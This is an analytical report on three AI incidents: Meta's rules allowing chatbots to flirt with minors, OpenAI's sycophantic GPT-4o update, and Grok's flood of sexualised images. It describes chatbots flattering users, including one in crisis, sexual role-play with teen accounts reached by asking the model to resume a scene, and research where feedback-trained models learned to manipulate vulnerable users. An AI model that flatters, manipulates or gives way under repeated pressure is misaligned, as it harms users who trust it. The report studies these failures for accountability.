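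The timing also counts against Meta. It removed the passages only after Reuters sent questions, early in August. The Office of Senator Markey overstated this slightly in a letter to Meta, saying that the company left the rules alone until Reuters made them public, but a difference of a few days does not help Meta much. Meta also had earlier reasons to review the rules. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would talk to minors about sex. On 27 May a group of state attorneys general cited that report in a letter to Meta about its personas (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Meta kept the passages after both the report and the letter.

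Stone called only some of the document an error. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to release the updated version or to comment on the examples about race and the royal family. Meta therefore has not disowned the rules on demeaning statements and false claims, and it is reasonable to treat them as its considered policy.

This was a policy incident in the sense used here, whichever meaning of "erroneous" is right, because Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, at least before August 2025. It is still unclear how many people at Meta knew about this permission and wanted it.

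### Companions and the push for engagement

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) gives the fullest account of why Meta loosened its rules. It relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the chatbots. By their account, Meta at first kept strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a company with advertisers and users of all ages. At the hacking conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers afterwards told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta relaxed the limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

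Staff warned that the exception would give adults access to sexualised characters presented as minors, and minors access to chatbots that would role-play sex. Meta went ahead anyway, according to the same people.

Meta had a commercial reason to allow romance. Its product staff had hoped people would use the characters to plan holidays, talk about sport or get help with history homework. Most wanted companionship, which often meant romance, so a strict rule against it would have limited the main use of the product. Zuckerberg was also afraid of missing another trend. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said in the autumn of 2024, according to employees. The Journal reported that Meta had loosened its guardrails to make the chatbots "as engaging as possible". The Journal published no usage figures, so the evidence about motive comes from employees' memories of what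 people said.

The Journal also ran hundreds of test conversations over several months. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused or changed the subject first, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Some user-made characters posed as children and took part in sexual role-play with adults. Meta called the tests manipulative and said the use they represented was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical".

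Meta has a point, since reporters looking for a failure will press harder than most users. But teenagers can also repeat a request, and Meta's own testers had found the same weakness. One employee wrote in an internal note that "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even with a user who had said they were 13.

That note implies that explicit talk with a 13-year-old broke Meta's rules, although romantic talk with minors was permitted. The explicit talk was therefore at least partly an accidental failure, because training did not make the chatbot keep to a limit that Meta had set. But allowing the chatbot to start a romance with a teenager brought it much closer to breaking that limit. Staff also knew about the fault while Meta was offering the product. If the people who kept it available had read the warnings, they were reckless, whatever the technical cause.

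After seeing the Journal's findings, Meta cut off sexual role-play through Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit conversation in the voices of celebrities it had paid. According to Fortune (2025), the celebrities' contracts had already restricted such use. Meta also built a separate version of its assistant for teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. This limit was close to the one in the Content Risk Standards, which allowed romance with a child but forbade sexual acts. The people who made these changes may never have read the document, but as late as the spring of 2025 Meta chose to block sexual content for minors while still allowing romance, which makes it harder to believe that the standards permitted romance by mistake.

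The Journal gives a mixed account of Zuckerberg's role. Safety staff wanted to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep minors away from characters capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg was reluctant, and at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives had joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from accessing user-made characters. The Journal cites documents from the time as well as employees for this last decision, making it the best supported of these decisions. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

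### The emails in the New Mexico case

More documents became public on 26 January 2026 in a filing from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta failed to protect children on Facebook and Instagram from sexual material and propositions. The filing included Meta employees' emails and messages about the companion chatbots, which the company released in early 2024. The state alleges that they show Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejecting its safety staff's recommendations. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes the messages in some detail.

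The first objections came in January 2024, when Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them, because such a product "sexualizes minors".

Two documents from February describe Zuckerberg's position at second hand. In one, an employee whose name is redacted relayed that Zuckerberg wanted the companions blocked from sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and did not want adults to use under-age characters for romance. According to the other, a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought that Meta should present the matter in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", that it should be "less restrictive than proposed", and that adults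 should be free to have "racier conversation on topics like sex".

In March one employee wrote to another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18.

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" he asked, and he predicted a backlash from society. His question was partly about Meta's reputation, and he was right about that.

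Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The phrase "Mark decision" comes from one employee's account of what managers said he had decided. Managers in large companies sometimes use the boss's name to end an argument, and these managers may have made his view sound firmer than it was. The summary of the February meeting is better evidence, though it is also in someone else's words.

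Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Plaintiffs do choose what to file, and Meta presumably has other emails that show its deliberations in a better light. Stone added that even this selection showed that Zuckerberg had directed Meta to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age ones for romance. That is a fair reading of the February message. But in April 2025, 14 months after that message, the Journal found that adults could still hold romantic role-play with characters who said they were in high school. The Journal had sent Meta transcripts from one sexualised schoolgirl character in February 2025, and the character was still available in April. Either Zuckerberg's direction had changed or Meta had failed to carry it out.

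The emails and the Journal's report broadly agree that safety staff asked for tighter limits and Zuckerberg wanted looser ones, except for explicit talk with young people. This agreement is some evidence that the account is accurate, even though the same reporter, Jeff Horwitz, wrote the Journal's article and covered the emails for Reuters. The emails do not depend on his sources, because they became public through legal discovery, in which a court can require a company to hand over its records.

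They also bear on the claim that the passage in the Content Risk Standards was an error. If the March 2024 exchange is accurate, Meta had people working on romantic chatbots for under-18s about 17 months before it said that no such conversations should have been allowed. A rule permitting romance with minors would then have described the product they were working on. But "under 18" includes 17-year-olds, and plans to offer them a romantic chatbot would not show that anyone meant to offer one to a child of eight. The general permission looks deliberate, while the worst example may well have been one drafter's bad judgement that others approved without reading closely.

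### Teenagers' access since August 2025

After the Reuters report, Meta changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm, according to The Decoder. In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025), the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to switch off their children's one-to-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed. By then, teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education and sport. The announcement came 19 months after the employee wrote about the "Mark decision". Staff had reportedly asked for parents to be able to turn off generative AI, but under Meta's plan its assistant would remain available whatever parents chose.

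On 23 January 2026, before most of these controls existed, Meta said that it would stop teenagers from using the characters at all. The pause applies worldwide to anyone who has given a teenager's birthday or whom Meta's software identifies as a likely teenager. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, pointed out that Meta had announced the pause quietly, in an update to its October post, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin. The trial may have hastened the decision, but Meta had already promised controls in October.

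The pause appears to still be in force. Meta said it would last "until the updated experience is ready" and has not announced that the characters are back for teenagers. Its later changes concern its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says that in April, parents who supervise a teenager's account became able to see which topics the teenager had discussed with the assistant over the previous seven days, but not the conversations themselves. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended this to its separate AI app on 5 October, along with a stricter content setting that parents can choose.

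The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico, so the company can no longer decide for itself whether to bring back romantic chats with teenagers there. A later settlement with other states has no such ban, according to Torrez, whom Gioino (2026) interviewed for *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*.

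## How did GPT-4o become sycophantic, and was its release an accident?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found that it praised almost everything they typed. This is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI's written rules forbade flattery, whereas Meta's had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually frank post-mortem, a developer's account of what caused an incident and what it will change. OpenAI had chosen to launch the update despite a warning, so although people often cite the episode as a typical accidental failure, that description fits the training well enough but not the decision to release.

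### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI announced "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o "more proactive". Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Many users disagreed about the personality. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Fortune described a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". Some replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, describes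 a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of this user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published the post-mortem on 2 May.

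### What went wrong in training

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

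The post-mortem gives no weights and does not explain what the primary signal measures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. An answer's total is its primary score plus its feedback score times the weight of feedback. With a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.78. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.05 to 0.95. The two tie at 0.9 when the weight is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher at any weight above that.

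Two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together, because the effect depends on the ratio between the weights. With the same numbers, one change might add user feedback at a weight of 0.2, while another, made for unrelated reasons, halves the weight of the primary signal.

| Version | Primary weight | Feedback weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
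| Feedback added | 1 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Primary halved | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Someone who tested either change alone would have approved it. This is roughly OpenAI's account, though the company has not explained how the other changes weakened the primary signal.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If β is 30 and the two answers about the business plan start out equally likely, the trained model flatters the user about 8% of the time when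 feedback is weighted 0.2 and about 95% of the time when it is weighted 0.5.

Shapira and his co-authors prove that, when training is light, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. To find out how often this happens, they took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

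If users like agreement, a signal that accurately measures their approval will reward agreement, so a model can become sycophantic without any malfunction. Shapira and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the users who asked the questions.

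However, people's preference for agreeable answers is weaker than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In another collection, which researchers designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims slightly more often.

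Whether training on human feedback teaches a model to flatter therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and how. ChatGPT's users, who rate replies about their own lives and plans, are probably closer to the Chatbot Arena voters. A developer that trains on their ratings gets plenty of cheap data, but also some of the worst bias toward flattery.

GPT-4o's memory of past conversations and its system prompt, a written instruction to the model, may also have contributed. OpenAI found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured something similar. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched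 with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

### Why testing did not stop it

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The update's automated evaluations and A/B test generally looked good.

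The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up through flattery will also get more of them in the test, so the fault looks like an improvement. A single rating also can't show that praise that pleases a user at first may annoy them days later.

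Some of the experienced staff who tried the update by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because it had good results and only a few testers had concerns, and admitted in its post-mortem that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe check.

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, and some experts were astounded that OpenAI had nothing similar, according to the Times. Such tests can miss manipulative behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback until it manipulated users, yet it often scored no worse than before on standard tests for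 sycophancy and toxicity. But their model had learned to manipulate only some users, whereas GPT-4o flattered so many people that users noticed over a weekend. A fairly crude test would probably have caught it.

### HH and GG

The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. By their account, engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the handful that did best on evaluations of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests of these, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

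The share of users who return each day is an engagement metric, a measure of how much or how often people use a product. OpenAI began tracking engagement metrics in early 2023. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research and who asked why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the daily return rate had become an important measure.

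Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check on HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But the Times reports that performance metrics outweighed these concerns in the decision.

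The Times account differs from OpenAI's post-mortem, which said that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true, since over-the-top validation is a matter of tone, and a conversation on Slack is not a formal objection. But if the testers described the behaviour as the Times reports, they had identified sycophancy, whether or not they formally used the word. OpenAI also conceded that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A specific complaint about a behaviour the company already worried about should have been much harder to overrule than a vague feeling that something was wrong.

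After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to the version it had released in late March, known internally as GG. That version had also done well with voters, reaching second place on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers GG as well as HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

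The new reward signal and the weakened primary one that the post-mortem describes may therefore explain why HH was worse than GG, but they do not explain the sycophancy of GG, which OpenAI released a month earlier. This matters because HH was in general use for only a few days. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and it describes ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer. OpenAI disputes how far chatbots cause such crises, but if sycophancy did contribute, most of it must have come from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw. OpenAI says GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

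### The evidence for an accident

OpenAI's published rules are good evidence that nobody there wanted a sycophantic model. The edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It requires the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". If a user's haiku has the wrong number of syllables, the assistant should mention it. Another section forbids even white lies, such as assuring a man who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. The rule against flattery was already in the February edition, from which The Decoder had quoted the same words.

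A contractor who followed the Model Spec would have rejected much of what HH wrote, whereas one who followed Meta's standards would have accepted a flirtatious reply to a child. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as an example of a model breaking them.

Nobody has found an instruction to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though it had done better in the A/B test than the alternatives, and explained in some detail how it had gone wrong. A company that wanted flattery to increase usage would have had reason to keep HH, or at least to tone it down a little and wait for the complaints to stop. Public ridicule no doubt influenced the decision, but the quick withdrawal is still consistent with OpenAI disliking the model's behavior.

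The rule against sycophancy would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy. The company ran a broad range of evaluations on maths, coding and chat, but none on sycophancy, even though its own rules had a section on it. OpenAI was already working on such evaluations when HH came out, so I would not infer that the rule was for show. Their absence does suggest that the rule had a lower priority than the things OpenAI measured.

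### Is choosing a metric choosing a policy?

A critic can accept all of this and still call the incident a policy, because OpenAI decided to reward users' approval in training and then chose between finished versions partly by how often people came back. A developer that selects for a metric gets whatever behaviour raises that metric. If the developer knows that flattery raises it, choosing the metric means accepting some flattery. The selection of HH resembles the experiment in which Shapira and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of several answers, except that OpenAI was choosing between whole models.

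The argument depends on what OpenAI knew, and the best evidence of that is a Wall Street Journal report of December 2025, which Low (2025) reproduces in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained it from the start on users' choices between pairs of answers, collected in ChatGPT millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena. ChatGPT's daily user count also rose, by what one person called a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

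If this is right, OpenAI's use of the thumbs signal in April 2025 relied more heavily on a method that it already used and that some of its staff already distrusted. OpenAI told the Journal that it carefully balances user feedback with expert review, "multiple safety systems" and extensive testing. That is hard to accept as a description of April 2025, because OpenAI conceded in its post-mortem that user feedback prevailed over the expert reviewers. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't count for too much.

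Researchers outside the company had also published a warning. In November 2024, Williams and colleagues reported that a model trained to please simulated users learned, in conversations resembling therapy, to encourage violence, drug use or theft in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment was more extreme than anything OpenAI did, since the users were simulated and the model had no other reward to restrain it. OpenAI's primary reward signal did provide such a restraint, but five months after the paper appeared, the company weakened it without noticing.

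The Times also quotes Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI (not the Krueger who objects to the word "accident"). She said that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about engagement in general, after describing debates at OpenAI in 2020 about an app whose users fell in love with its chatbots, though people often repeat the quote as if she meant the April update. Her remark is evidence that OpenAI knew engagement could harm vulnerable people, but it does not show that anyone predicted what HH would do.

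Developers always choose their reward signals, but that does not make every training fault a policy, because some faults are easier to foresee than others. OpenAI could not be expected to predict that rewarding playful language would make its "Nerdy" personality keep mentioning goblins, but anyone who rewards approval should consider the risk of flattery. Google's pictures of historical figures are a closer comparison. Google wanted its system to vary the people it drew, and the system did so in the wrong places. OpenAI's choice was less direct, since it chose a score and training produced a behaviour that raised it, but the result was about as easy to foresee.

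A better objection is that approval and return visits are signs of a useful product. Users press thumbs-down when they get a wrong answer, and most people return to ChatGPT because it helped them. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreement, which supports her because it implies that users mostly reward things other than flattery. A developer that ignored its users' opinions would also make worse products, and possibly preachier ones.

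Using the metric was therefore defensible, but trusting it over the people whose job was to notice its failures was much less so. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI ran a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but it gave OpenAI good reason not to treat a higher return rate as proof that a version was better for its users. OpenAI had also been willing to release updates based on user preference alone. In August 2024, it announced one that users "tend to prefer", while admitting that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

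### Which parts were fault and which were choice

The training failure was accidental. OpenAI chose to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but it did not choose to weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and seems not to have realised that the combined changes would do so. OpenAI was also negligent in not testing for sycophancy, because it had written a rule against it, had discussed the risk, and could have looked at how Anthropic tested for it.

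OpenAI chose to release HH because it decided that good metrics should outweigh its testers' doubts, though it did not set out to release a sycophantic model. If the company's account is right, this decision was negligent rather than reckless, because the testers' concern was too vague for anyone to foresee the harm. If the employees' account is right, it was closer to reckless, since managers would have known that the model was sycophantic, though they may still have expected it to be merely irritating. None of the reported warnings about HH mentioned people in crisis. OpenAI would be more to blame if such a warning were found.

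Returning to GG was the most deliberate of OpenAI's decisions. By then the company knew what sycophancy looked like, and Altman described both GG and HH as too sycophantic. On 2 May, after GG was back in place, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. It kept GG for its better maths, science and coding, accepting a known side effect in return for a benefit. Any harm from GG's flattery after OpenAI brought it back therefore belongs with the policy incidents, even though the trade may have been reasonable, since GG was less sycophantic than HH and an older version would have been worse at other things.

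OpenAI has not named the people who approved HH or published what the Model Behavior team wrote about it. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show how specific the team's warning was and who read it before the launch.

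## Were Grok's sexualised images a design choice or misuse by users?

xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on its own software. About six months later, Grok flooded X with sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women and some apparently children, and this time the company blamed the users who had asked for them. Three American states have since sued, alleging that it launched Grok without adequate safeguards despite knowing the risks. The company's name has changed in the meantime. As KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains, Musk folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

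### From the "spicy" setting to the January limits

xAI had always sold Grok as more permissive than its rivals. It promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Virginia now quotes against it, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. In 2025 it added a "Spicy" mode to Grok Imagine, its tool for making pictures and videos, which let users turn AI-generated pictures into sexualised clips. At that stage the feature belonged to a separate app, where xAI had made it somewhat harder to use photos of real people, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups that had already complained about it.

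In December 2025 xAI opened image generation and editing to all users. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo, tag @grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly without the consent of the person in it. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women, and some asked it to do the same to children.

xAI first responded by restricting the image tools to paying users. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Virginia alleges that users could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company. They accepted that its limits seemed to have reduced the number of images, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, but they doubted that the safeguards would last.

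### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures Grok had made. They estimated that Grok had posted three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which 23,000 appeared to depict children. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, gives the rates as 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the totals produce those rates only over eleven days.

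The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Guessing the age of someone in an artificial picture adds further doubt. The estimate of three million is statistically much more reliable because it is based on about 13,000 sampled pictures, but it depends on what the researchers counted as sexualised.

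The New York Times separately counted 4.4 million images in nine days, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. At least 41% of them, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This figure is compatible with the higher estimate because it is a minimum, covers fewer days and includes only women. On either count, sexualised images were a large share of what people made with Grok's image tools on X.

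Neither count shows how many pictures were illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. That claim is not in the study, and whether a sexualised picture meets the legal definition depends on the picture and the country.

### How governments responded

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on it in October. The European Commission's investigation is also still open. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect in early December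 2026.

In the United States, California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and Baltimore sued in March. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification technology in May, and xAI sued to block it a few days before it was due to take effect (Fortune, 2026). The lawsuit seems at odds with xAI's statement that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, but a company can object to such images and still think that a law against them is unconstitutional.

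### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that Grok was lagging behind its competitors and that Musk led a decision to make it stand out through sexual content. It says xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to gain users, and that the weakness of the remaining safeguards was "not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made much the same claim in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), saying SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place".

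Virginia's most direct evidence comes from system prompts that xAI published. In them, xAI allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is under age, and placed minimal restrictions on sexual content. If so, xAI had written instructions for how Grok should treat doubtful cases, much as Meta had written rules for how its chatbots could talk to children.

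Assuming good intent is a reasonable rule for a chatbot that answers questions, since a model that treats every user as suspect will refuse many harmless requests. People also call grown women girls, but "teenage" is harder to defend because five of the seven teenage years come before 18. When a user wants a sexual picture, mistaking a minor for an adult is far worse than refusing unnecessarily, so a careful developer would tell the model to refuse when in doubt. Virginia will still need to show that these lines governed the image tools and not just Grok's written replies.

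Virginia also compares xAI with its competitors. It argues that most major AI developers designed their products not to produce sexualised images at all, in order to avoid making them of people who had not consented. Oregon lists protections that it calls industry standard and alleges that Grok lacked adequate versions of them:

- red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a system misbehave
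- filters on what users ask for and on what the model produces
- evaluations by independent outsiders
- monitoring of the ways users found around the limits

If the comparison is accurate, the danger was well known in the industry and xAI could have guarded against it without copying its competitors. A developer may reasonably think that adults should be able to make erotic pictures of invented people, and xAI could have allowed those while blocking edits to photos of real people. X announced roughly this limit on 14 January, about two weeks after the flood of images began, so it cannot have been very difficult to add.

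Virginia makes a weaker claim about the paywall, that restricting the tools to paying users did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall gives the company a commercial interest in whatever people pay to make. But it also reduces the number of users and ties each request to a payment, which ought to deter some people and help the police find others. Virginia has not shown how many people subscribed for this purpose. The decision matters more as evidence of what xAI knew, because the pictures were already all over its own site when it chose to leave the tools running for subscribers.

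Both lawsuits rely heavily on investigative reporting. They contain a good deal of evidence about what xAI released and how it advertised it, but much less about what its managers said to each other beforehand.

### New Mexico's claim that xAI ignored warnings

New Mexico's complaint makes stronger allegations about what managers knew. Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed it on 1 December 2026 and named Musk personally as a defendant. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes its allegation that Grok provided users in the state with abuse material "depicting real children living in the State". *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the state also alleges staff, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok tended to make such images, sometimes unprompted, and that management dismissed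 the warnings.

Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's press release does not date the employees' warnings to managers. If employees gave the warnings before December 2025, xAI released the tools to everyone knowing what would probably happen. If they gave them in January, when anyone could already see the problem on X, the warnings show only that the company was slow to act.

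A former engineer's lawsuit suggests that xAI received at least some warnings early. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim alleges he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety. He also alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to give its leaders a presentation on safety. These are one man's allegations in a dispute over his dismissal, and a general complaint about safety is less damning than a specific warning about pictures of children.

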